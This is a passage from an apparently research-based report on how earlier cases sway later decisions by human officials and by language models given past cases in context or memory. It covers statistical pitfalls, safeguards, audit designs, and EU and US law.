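Experiments on sports and exams suggest that the direction of the effect depends on what the judge is looking for. Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison*, found that gymnasts' scores at the 2004 Olympics moved toward the previous gymnast's score. According to Kramer's summary, they then experimentally changed the gymnasts' apparent nationalities, and scores moved toward the previous gymnast's score when the two seemed to come from the same country and away from it when they seemed to come from different ones.

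In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, Haar (2004) had participants grade two students on an exam, the first of whom did either well or badly. Beforehand, a seemingly unrelated task led participants to focus on either similarities or differences. The second student's grade was more likely to move toward the first student's after the similarity task and away from it after the difference task. Across three experiments, the movement toward the first student's grade was stronger than the movement away from it.

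According to the selective accessibility model, the theory behind this work, a judge first guesses whether two cases are alike and then looks for evidence that fits the guess. An examiner who expects a second good student will notice the good answers. Haar tested this in a simulated exam where participants chose the questions. They asked harder questions of students they expected to do well, especially early in the exam.

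The theory fits the Old Bailey and Cook County results but not the asylum ones. It predicts that judges who have just granted a claim will be more generous to an applicant of the same nationality, but the asylum judges were considerably less generous. Interviewers also contrasted a candidate more strongly with the previous one when both were the same gender.

One possible reply is that a judge who hears many claims from one country takes the similarities for granted and looks for differences. Kramer suggests something like this for synchronized diving, where judges watch for mismatches between the two divers. But then the theory can explain any result, unless researchers measure, separately from the ruling, whether the judge was looking for similarities or differences.

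### Outcome and facts as opposing influences

An earlier case could also pull and push at the same time. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek's decisions moved toward the recorded outcomes of past cases but away from their facts. Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, found a similar pattern in people. They had 25 women rate the attractiveness of 80 faces, each shown twice, on a scale from 1 to 8. They then fitted this formula:

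rating(t) = β0 + β1·face(t) + β2·rating(t−1) + β3·face(t−1) + error

A participant's next rating rose by 0.21 points for each extra point they had given the previous face, and fell by 0.23 points for each extra point in other people's average rating of that previous face.

However, a slow change in a participant's strictness would produce the same pattern. If she rated the last face higher than other people did, she is probably rating generously at the time, and her next rating will be high too. In the regression, this generosity appears as the gap between her previous rating and the previous face's rating by others, so the previous rating gets a positive coefficient and the previous face a negative one, β3. Her rating rose by 1.09 points for each extra point that others gave a face, so drift alone predicts a β3 of −0.21 × 1.09, or −0.23, which matches the measured value. The averages therefore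 can't distinguish two opposing influences from no influence.

Huang and colleagues describe an experiment by Pegors and colleagues (2015) that avoids most of this problem. Participants alternated between rating how dark a person's hair was and how attractive a face was. Their attractiveness ratings moved toward the number they had just given for hair, but away from the attractiveness of the face they had just seen. A change in how strictly participants rated can't easily explain the second result, because they hadn't rated that face for attractiveness.

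This suggests a hypothesis about the conflicting court results, although no study of officials has tested it directly. Suppose a previous grant makes the next grant more likely, while a strong previous claim makes it less likely. The regression on the previous ruling would then measure the sum of the two:

b1 = pull of a grant − (push per point of claim strength × D)

D is how much stronger granted claims are than denied ones, on average. Suppose the pull is 4 percentage points and the push is 0.1 percentage points for each point on a 100-point scale of strength. In a court where granted claims are 60 points stronger, b1 is 4 − 6 = −2, so rulings would tend to alternate. In another court with the same pull and push, granted claims might be only 20 points stronger because rulings depend more on luck. There b1 is 4 − 2 = +2, so rulings would tend to repeat.

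The results for loan officers are evidence against this account. With officers' own ratings of the previous file held constant, approving that file should have made them more likely to approve the next, but it still made them less likely to. The sample was small, however, and the corresponding test for asylum judges measured claim strength too crudely to settle the matter.

People and models may also differ in what carries over from one judgment to the next. When Huang and colleagues alternated faces with ringtones, people's ratings still moved toward the previous number, but the quality of the previous item no longer mattered. When Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek past cases based on a different request under the same policy, the outcomes of those cases mostly stopped influencing its decisions, but the facts of the cases still shifted its approval rate by 17 percentage points.

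An experiment could settle the question by varying the facts and the outcome separately. Researchers would give each official either a strong file or a weak one, and randomly assign them to write a ruling that grants or denies it. The officials would then all decide the same close case. Models would get the same files and rulings. A second group would decide the first file freely, to check whether people react to assigned rulings as they do to their own. Running some sessions with panels and some with numerical awards would test two of the other explanations.

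### When earlier cases are useful evidence

A new decision maker who doesn't know what a typical case looks like has good reason to learn from the first few. Suppose a judge should grant claims that are stronger than the typical one. The judge starts with a guess about typical strength, and the guess is worth as much as k real cases. After n cases, the best estimate is

estimate = (k × first guess + total strength of the n cases) / (k + n)

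After n cases, each case has a weight of 1/(k + n) in the estimate. If k is 4, that weight is 20% after one case, 7% after ten and 0.25% after 400. A strong claim raises the estimate, so the next claim looks weaker. This negative dependence arises even though the judge is reasoning correctly.

The effect should soon become tiny as a judge sees more cases. If half of all claims deserve a grant and their strength follows a bell curve, granting the previous claim instead of denying it lowers the next applicant's chance by about 64/(k + n) percentage points, or 0.16 points after 400 cases. Among asylum judges with more than eight years on the bench, the measured drop was 1.6 points in the sample with the largest effect. Under this formula, a drop that large would be expected from a judge who had seen fewer than 40 cases.

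Learning is a poor explanation for how asylum judges reacted to their latest ruling. Recent cases should count for more if the mix of claims changes, for instance when a war breaks out. A judge who expected the typical strength of claims to shift by half a standard deviation over 400 cases would be right to give the latest case a weight of about 2.5%, enough to explain the 1.6 points. But the case before it would deserve almost the same weight, and asylum judges reacted much more to the latest ruling.

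The model also assumes a relative standard, which makes sense for a scholarship with limited places, although candidates should then compete with the whole field, not mainly with the previous interviewee. A relative standard doesn't suit asylum decisions, because an applicant's fear of persecution is no less well founded when someone else has a stronger claim. A judge can learn from earlier cases how to read the evidence, such as what genuine documents from a country look like, but not how many people to admit.

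Even reasonable learning can be unfair to whoever comes first. In *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) describe how judges avoid extreme scores early in a series, and suggest this is because the judges are still calibrating their scale. Gymnastics coaches exploit this by sending their best performer last.

Researchers could separate learning from bias by giving half of a group of new officials 50 sample files with the correct answers before they start. If the officials were only learning the standard, this training should almost eliminate their reaction to the previous case. The researchers could also move one very strong file to different places among the earlier cases. In this model, the file's position would affect someone who overreacts to the latest case, but not someone who is learning properly.

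### Precedent

Under the doctrine of precedent, a court must sometimes follow an earlier ruling even if it disagrees, so that people can predict how the law will treat them. Troop and Lagnado distinguish a higher court's rulings, which are binding, from those of a court at the same level, which are only persuasive. They also separate consistency within the legal system from an individual's wish to look consistent.

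Yao and colleagues cite a formal account in which a ruling binds later cases that are at least as strong for the side that won. Under this account, a past refund for a crooked shower head would require the company to give a refund in the hot-water case, but a past refund for having no water at all would not.

DeepSeek's decisions roughly fit this account, since it approved more often after weak cases had succeeded than after strong ones had. Some of its reliance on recorded outcomes may be a sensible use of precedent, as long as the company stands behind those outcomes. But Yao and colleagues told it to apply the written criteria, so a wrongly recorded decision shouldn't have overridden them. Precedent also can't explain why the facts of past cases influenced it when no outcome was shown, since there was no ruling to follow.

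A precedent counts because of its reasoning and because the relevant facts of the two cases are alike, and the losing side can argue that it doesn't apply. Its force doesn't fade after one more trial, as the previous verdict's effect largely did in Bindler and Hjalmarsson's Old Bailey data, or grow because two defendants share a race, as the effect of a murder sentence did in Cook County.

People's own accounts are a poor guide to which kind of influence affected them. After deciding both of Troop and Lagnado's shipwreck cases, 88% of participants said that each case should be decided on its merits rather than in the same way as similar cases, and 61% said that the first case hadn't influenced them. Yet the order of the cases clearly changed how reasonable they found the defence of the sailors who killed the apprentice.

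Precedent can also make the effect of case order permanent. If a real court reacted to order as participants did in the case of the patient with multiple sclerosis, the case that happened to come first could determine the law for everyone who came later.

Researchers could test whether officials and models use precedent properly by showing them an earlier ruling, with or without reasons, on a case that shares either the legally relevant facts or only an irrelevant one, such as the applicant's nationality. A reasoned ruling on a case with the same relevant facts should influence their decision, whether they read it that morning or a month earlier, but a ruling without reasons on an applicant who merely comes from the same country should not.

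### Why 3 points and 39 points are not comparable

The largest main estimate for asylum judges is a drop of 3.3 percentage points after a grant, while changing recorded outcomes moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 points. The asylum figure is an average over easy and hard cases, whereas Yao and colleagues deliberately tested DeepSeek on close calls, so the about twelvefold difference doesn't show how much more easily the model is influenced.

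The size of the bias can depend heavily on how close the case is. The umpires' bias, for example, was at least ten times as large on close pitches as on obvious ones. If a tenth of asylum claims were close calls and the previous ruling affected only those, an average effect of 3.3 points would mean an effect of 33 points on the close calls. Likewise, an effect of 39 points on a tenth of refund requests, with none on the rest, would average 3.9 points across all requests. Nobody knows the real share of close calls in either setting.

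DeepSeek saw three past cases with the same outcome, all near-copies of the new request, while the asylum estimate concerns one previous ruling on a different person. The two effects also go in opposite directions. The test with past cases based on a different request is a closer match to the asylum estimate. Its shift was only about two points per case, if each contributed equally, and could be due to chance.

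A fair comparison would give the same ordinary files, in random orders, to officials and to models that keep earlier files and decisions in context. Detecting a 3.3-point effect would take about 3,700 pairs of consecutive decisions, for example from 195 officials with 20 files each. Models could also decide each file many times, each time in a fresh context, to show which files are close calls for them. Officials would remember a file they had already seen, so researchers would have to use disagreement between officials as a rough substitute.

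### Averages that hide opposite effects

An average effect near zero doesn't prove that earlier cases have no influence. For asylum judges, the estimate of −1.6 points across all same-day cases is a weighted average of −3.3 for claims of the same type and +1.7 for mixed pairs. The +1.7 may be chance, but if it is real, a court with more mixed pairs could have an average effect of zero even though the order of cases changed many rulings.

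Recorded outcomes also shifted Claude Opus 5.5's decisions in different directions on different requests, so the shifts partly cancelled out in the average. To detect such shifts, researchers can measure the shift for each request in two separate sets of runs, multiply the two measurements, and average the products across requests. Suppose recorded approvals make a model 20 points more likely to approve half of the requests and 20 points less likely to approve the rest. The average shift is zero, but the product is 400 for every request, because 20 × 20 and −20 × −20 are both 400. The square root of 400 gives the typical shift of 20 points. If the recorded outcomes had no influence, the measurements would contain only random error, and the products would be positive about as often as negative and average about zero.

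That method fails if opposite effects cancel within each file, as they nearly did for DeepSeek when the records were correct. Researchers can detect both effects only by changing the outcomes and the facts separately. Changing only the outcomes would also miss the effect of past cases on GPT-6.1 Sol, which didn't follow recorded outcomes. It agreed with the human consensus in 94.9% of decisions without past cases, but less often whenever Yao and colleagues showed it past cases without their outcomes, whether the facts of those cases were strong or weak.

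## Safeguards for people, AI systems and the two together

Paying loan officers for accuracy is the only safeguard for human decision makers that has worked in a randomised experiment. Only correlations or arguments support the others. With AI systems, unlike with people, a program can withhold the earlier cases, but this has drawbacks too.

### Safeguards for people

| Safeguard | Evidence | Main cost |
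|---|---|---|
| Paying for accuracy | Tested in a randomised experiment | Someone must know the right answers |
| More time per file | Correlation | Fewer decisions and longer waits |
| Separating similar cases | Mostly correlation | Harder scheduling |
| Random order | Loan officers were biased despite it | Urgent cases need exceptions |
| Independent second decision | Proposed | More than twice the work |

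The experimenters in the loan study could reward accuracy because they had a correct answer for every file. Banks could do something similar, since they eventually find out which of their borrowers repay. Asylum rulings can't be marked that way, and Chen and colleagues report that American immigration judges receive a fixed federal salary without bonuses. The wrong reward could also do harm. The strongest scheme in the loan study fined officers for approving a bad loan but not for rejecting a good one, and an asylum office that penalised only wrongful grants would push its judges toward refusal. A safer version might have a panel decide a random sample of files again, considering each file separately, and tell judges how often the panel agreed with them. No one seems to have tested whether this reduces sequence effects.

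Loan officers with a postgraduate education were less biased, and the bias was about 25% smaller among umpires one standard deviation more accurate than average. Loan officers who spent longer on a file were also less biased, but this may be because careful people take longer and are less biased however much time they have. A court could test whether extra time reduces bias by giving it to randomly chosen hearings. If every hearing became a quarter longer, judges would hear a fifth fewer cases in the same total time.

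Separating similar cases has somewhat better support. The asylum judges' bias was about three times as strong when consecutive applicants shared a nationality. Interruptions also seem to help. The umpires' bias fell from 1.5 percentage points to 0.9 when the data also included calls separated by other pitches. About 60% of the calls were uninterrupted, which implies almost no bias after an interruption. Chen and colleagues also cite a laboratory study by Gold and Hester (2008), in which people showed less of the gambler's fallacy after the coin was left to "rest".

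A clerk could therefore alternate between types of claim. But courts may have good reasons to group similar cases, such as having an interpreter for only one day. Alternating could also replace one bias with another, since the estimate for mixed pairs of asylum claims was positive, though unreliable.

Random order spreads the harm fairly but doesn't reduce it. The loan officers were biased even though they saw their files in random order. When a grant makes the next grant less likely, the applicant who comes next is still harmed, but in a random queue every applicant has the same chance of being in that position. The bias therefore can't fall mainly on prisoners without lawyers or on whichever group the clerk schedules last, though two people with equally strong claims can still end up with different chances of success. Random order also makes an audit much more reliable, because strong cases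 no longer arrive together.

An independent second decision helps less with close calls than one might expect. Suppose two judges decide every case separately, and a third breaks ties. The first judge's vote matters only when the other two disagree. If each judge has a 95% chance of granting a claim, the other two disagree 9.5% of the time, so a shift of four percentage points in the first judge's chances moves the outcome by only 0.4 points. If each has a 50% chance, the other two disagree half the time, and the same shift moves the outcome by two points. But the other two judges have also just decided other cases, which may have shifted their chances too. If all three judges' chances shift by four points in the 50% case, and the shifts are unrelated, their combined effect is typically √3 × 2, or about 3.5 points, almost as much as with a single judge.

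The better argument for second decisions is that they correct ordinary mistakes. If each judge is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three is right 84% of the time. Removing sequence effects would improve a court's accuracy far less. The second judge should see the files in a different order and without the first ruling, which could anchor the second judge's decision.

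### Safeguards for AI systems

| Safeguard | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context for each case | Removes the influence by design | More text to process, and no view of similar cases |
| Mixing likely approvals and denials | Tested, without a clear benefit | Someone must predict the answers first |
| Balanced orderings | Small gain in one of two simulations | Many runs of every case |
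| Statistical correction | Worked in simulations | Many runs of every case |
| Checking stored outcomes | Inferred from experiments that changed them | Staff time |
| Limiting what enters memory | Tested on other kinds of task | Fewer past decisions to be consistent with |

*AMEL* recommends a fresh context wherever a single changed verdict does real damage, but warns that it costs more. The difference in cost depends on the alternative. Suppose an office has 3,000 words of policy and 20 claims of 500 words each. Sending everything in one request takes 13,000 words, and sending each claim separately with the policy takes 70,000. Adding the claims to a conversation one at a time, and resending the whole conversation each time, takes 165,000 words, even without the model's answers. Many providers charge less for text that repeats the start of an earlier request, which reduces the cost of the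 last two methods.

The more serious drawback is lost consistency. A model that sees each claim alone can't compare it with a nearly identical one it refused yesterday, and its answers to close calls vary by chance. An office can reduce this variation by running each case several times and taking the majority answer. It could also show the model the same few reviewed examples with every case. These examples might make the model stricter or more lenient, but they would do so equally for everyone, regardless of queue order.

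If fresh contexts for every case are too expensive, *AMEL* suggests reserving them for items the model is unsure about. That would leave most of the shift uncorrected. Items that a model answered inconsistently when it saw them alone made up 12% of the study's measurements and, by the study's averages, account for only about 28% of the total shift. The rest comes from items the model had always answered the same way.

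Mixing likely approvals with likely denials also looks like a weaker safeguard on inspection. *AMEL* compared sorted and mixed items with three small models. Mixing stopped the rise in "no" answers, but it also removed the trend in the items that could have caused that rise. In the mixed order, the models' answers were further, on average, from those they gave to each item alone (0.46 standard deviations, against 0.07 in the sorted order). This doesn't prove that mixing makes things worse, because opposite shifts may have cancelled out in the sorted order.

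A balanced ordering goes further by having the model judge the same cases several times in carefully chosen orders. The Williams square, a design from 1949, is the standard example. For four cases A, B, C and D it looks like this:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Run 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Run 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Run 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each case appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the other cases once. If D is so strong that whatever follows it looks weak, this affects A, B and C once each. The average of a case's four verdicts is still influenced by its neighbours, but every case has nearly the same mix of neighbours.

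*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* compared the Williams square with random orders in simulations of six proposals, one of them slightly better than the rest. The square raised the chance of picking the best proposal by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points with a simulated judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which had strongly favoured whatever came first. It made no detectable difference with a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had treated all positions about equally. The square balances which case comes immediately before each one, but not which cases come earlier, and a full square for 30 cases takes 30 runs, or 900 verdicts.

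Statistical correction uses Li and Ding's formula to separate a proposal's quality from the effects of order and batch. It is mainly used to compare groups. For example, if the model gives every proposal in one group log-odds of −1, each has a 27% chance of acceptance. In another group, half the proposals might have log-odds of −3 (a 5% chance) and half +1 (a 73% chance). Both groups average −1, but the second group's acceptance rate is 39%. In a simulation of groups with equal average quality but different spreads, a test on plain acceptance rates wrongly found a difference in quality 18% of the time with 30 batches and 55% with 150. Tests based on the formula were wrong about 5% of the time with enough batches.

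That gap between the groups would exist even if the model had no memory, so the right measure depends on the question. Approval rates are the right measure of whether applicants from one country get fewer approvals. The correction also requires many verdicts on the same cases, and an office that can run every file 30 times can judge each file alone instead.

The instructions that Yao and colleagues tried only reduced the influence of recorded outcomes, so someone has to check the records in a memory store. The records the program fetches most often are a sensible place to start. In the rough estimate from DeepSeek's results, errors could start to multiply once a wrong record had appeared with more than about four close calls, so a person could review each record before it reaches that number. Yao and colleagues also mention an older technique that removes a record when the most similar ones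 have a different outcome. This works for isolated mistakes, but if the system has already copied an early error several times, the technique could delete the one correct record.

Correct records can do harm too, since they made two of the largest models agree less often with human reviewers. An office could instead store only rulings that a person has confirmed, or not show the model past cases at all. Both approaches reduce consistency somewhat, because a company that stops showing the model its past refunds may start treating identical customers differently. Among the agents that stored their own work, a strict check on what entered memory worked best. In most tests, tagging biased text also worked better than a standing instruction.

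*AMEL* also suggests monitoring the running share of approvals for drift. This might catch a model that has started to repeat its previous decisions, but it would miss one that alternates between approving and rejecting, because alternation keeps the share of approvals unusually close to the expected rate.

### Combining the two

A person and an AI system can check each other only if neither sees the other's answer first. An office could have a caseworker decide each claim, run the model on it separately in a fresh context, and send disagreements to a second caseworker. The first caseworker then can't anchor on the model's answer, as they could if it were shown to them as advice. If the two disagree on 15% of claims, this adds 15% more human decisions, whereas having a second caseworker decide every claim would double them.

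Running the model repeatedly on the same claim could also identify close calls. A claim it approves in 11 of 20 separate runs is a good candidate for a second reader. But the model's close calls may not be the cases an experienced judge finds hard. The model can also give the same wrong answer in all 20 runs, so the second reader should also see a random sample of the claims on which its answers were unanimous. Nobody appears to have tested either arrangement on asylum, parole or loan files.

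### Auditing human decisions

An audit of judges uses the regression on the previous ruling, and the main difficulty is the amount of data. An audit of 3,700 decisions would miss a true effect of 3.3 percentage points about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the effect has to be 2.8 standard errors. Since the standard error is about 1/√N,

N = (2.8 / 0.033)² ≈ 7,200 decisions

A judge who hears two asylum cases a day, 240 days a year, would need 15 years to hear 7,200 cases. But the 3.3-point estimate applies to only about a sixth of asylum decisions, so collecting 7,200 of those from one judge would take about 90 years.

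Audits must therefore pool decisions from many judges. A system of 250 judges with the same caseload would produce enough suitable decisions in four to five months. The audit must control for each judge's usual leniency, or it will find positive dependence between successive decisions where none exists. A pooled audit can show that a court has a problem, but it can't identify the judges responsible or the applicants affected.

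For each decision, the court should record the exact time, the case's place in the day's order, the type of claim, the applicant's nationality and whether the order was random. The main analysis had to leave out many of the asylum records because several cases shared a single time stamp. The court should also choose its main comparison before looking at the results.

### Auditing an AI system

Nobody can erase a judge's memory and repeat a hearing, but a tester can run a model on the same file again with a different history. The following procedure adapts the audit by Yao and colleagues to real cases:

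1. Draw a random sample of past cases and add some close calls, which the model approves in 25% to 75% of runs when it sees them alone.
2. Run each case many times with the history the model originally had, including any records fetched from memory.
3. Run it again with the history emptied. If a memory search was part of the process, leave the search in place and have it return nothing, so that only the past cases are missing.
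4. Reverse the order of the earlier cases. Any change now comes from the order alone.
5. Swap the recorded outcomes and keep the facts, then swap the facts and keep the outcomes.
6. For a memory store, reverse every outcome in a copy of the store and let the program search it as usual.
7. Repeat the audit whenever the model, its instructions or the way it searches for past cases changes.

A tester would need about 3,600 runs with each of two histories to detect an average shift of 3.3 points among close calls. The total of 7,200 is the same as in the audit of judges, but a computer can finish the runs in hours. For a single case, about 100 runs with each history are enough to detect a change from 40% to 60% approval with 80% power.

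None of this works without a complete log. It should contain:

- the full text sent to the model, with earlier cases in their original order
- the identity of every record fetched and the outcome it showed at the time
- the exact model version and settings
- the model's answer and the final decision
- whether the person deciding saw the model's answer first

The model version is easy to overlook. *AMEL* notes that some providers' model names don't identify a fixed version, so the same name may later refer to a different model. Providers also retire old models, and nobody can then rerun the case on them. The log will also contain other applicants' files, which in asylum cases may include accounts of torture, so access to the log has to be restricted.

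The office also needs a rule for when to reopen a refusal. It could run the model 100 times with the history and 100 times without it, and reopen the refusal if the approval rate is at least 20 percentage points higher without the history. Among close calls that the history doesn't affect, only about two in 1,000 would reach this threshold by chance. The rule would catch about half of the cases with a true 20-point shift and over 90% of those with a 30-point shift. A person who hasn't seen either answer should decide each reopened claim.

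A second rule could cover stored outcomes that turn out to be wrong. The office would search the log for every later case in which the model was given the wrong outcome, and rerun those cases without it. In asylum and parole, both rules should probably apply only to refusals, because it would be harsh to correct the office's own mistake by taking protection away from someone who did nothing wrong.

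### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. The Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page identifies four high-risk uses in that field. According to the text of the Act on the website Springlex, these include helping authorities examine asylum applications and assess the reliability of the evidence. The Act's high-risk list also includes tools that help judges with legal research.

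The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *high risk ai systems* that a listed system doesn't count as high-risk if it meets one of several conditions and poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't significantly affect the decision. One condition covers tools that only prepare an assessment. A company could argue that this includes a program that summarises asylum interviews, although no system that profiles people can be exempt. Another condition covers tools that look for deviations from past patterns of decisions without replacing human review, which could include software that audits judges for sequence effects.

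These duties aren't in force yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for high-risk uses such as asylum, justice and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers how providers manage quality.

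Three of the coming duties bear on earlier cases, at least as the EU published them in 2024:

- **Logs.** High-risk systems must record events automatically, and companies and authorities must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't say that a log must include the earlier cases a model could read. Six months may also be too short for someone whose appeal takes a year.
- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand and override the system, and must stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. Nothing requires them to watch for the influence of their own last decision.
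- **Feedback loops.** The European Commission's *Article 15* page shows that developers must eliminate or reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. But this applies only to systems that "continue to learn" after release.

It is unclear whether a fixed model with a growing memory store "continues to learn", because its weights don't change but its decisions can. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a feedback loop as a cycle from a model's output back to its input, which fits a memory store well. A shared context that disappears at the end of the day is harder to call learning. A judge who works without AI has no duties under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act.

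In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit a right to the specific reasons. Under the regulation that implements it, a lender must give the reasons that actually counted and can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. If an earlier application influenced the decision, a notice that mentions only income and debts is incomplete, but a loan officer who doesn't know about the influence can't report it.

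Applicants who lose an asylum case in immigration court can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then ask a federal court to review the result. The federal court must accept the findings of fact unless any reasonable decision maker would have had to reach a different conclusion. This standard protects applicants from outrageous rulings but is nearly useless against sequence effects, which matter most when a reasonable judge could have decided either way.

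Prisoners seeking parole have even weaker protection. The US Supreme Court held in *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011) that where state law gives prisoners an interest in parole, the Constitution requires only a chance to be heard and a statement of the reasons for refusal, though states can offer more. A board can give good reasons for refusing parole even if it would have granted it an hour earlier.

### Whether an applicant could find out

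An applicant almost certainly can't find out whether a human judge's previous ruling affected their case. Their file doesn't show how the previous case ended. A lawyer could request court records, as researchers have done, and might prove that judges in general react to their last ruling, but that wouldn't show what happened in one particular case. If judges grant 29% of applications, a 3.3-point effect raises the refusal rate after a grant from 71% to about 73.3%. So only about three in every 100 refusals that follow a grant would have been grants without the influence, and nobody can identify which ones.

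An applicant refused by an AI system could have much better evidence. Suppose reruns show that the model refuses the claim 20% of the time without the earlier cases and 80% of the time with them. Then at least three-quarters of the refusals made with the earlier cases are due to those cases, and a court might well find that persuasive.

The applicant would first have to know that the office used AI. The EU Act will require authorities to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and will give those affected a right to an explanation of the system's role. Neither duty clearly covers which earlier cases were in the model's input. The applicant also couldn't simply receive the log, because it contains other people's files. An appeal court or an independent auditor could run the test instead and release only the two approval rates.
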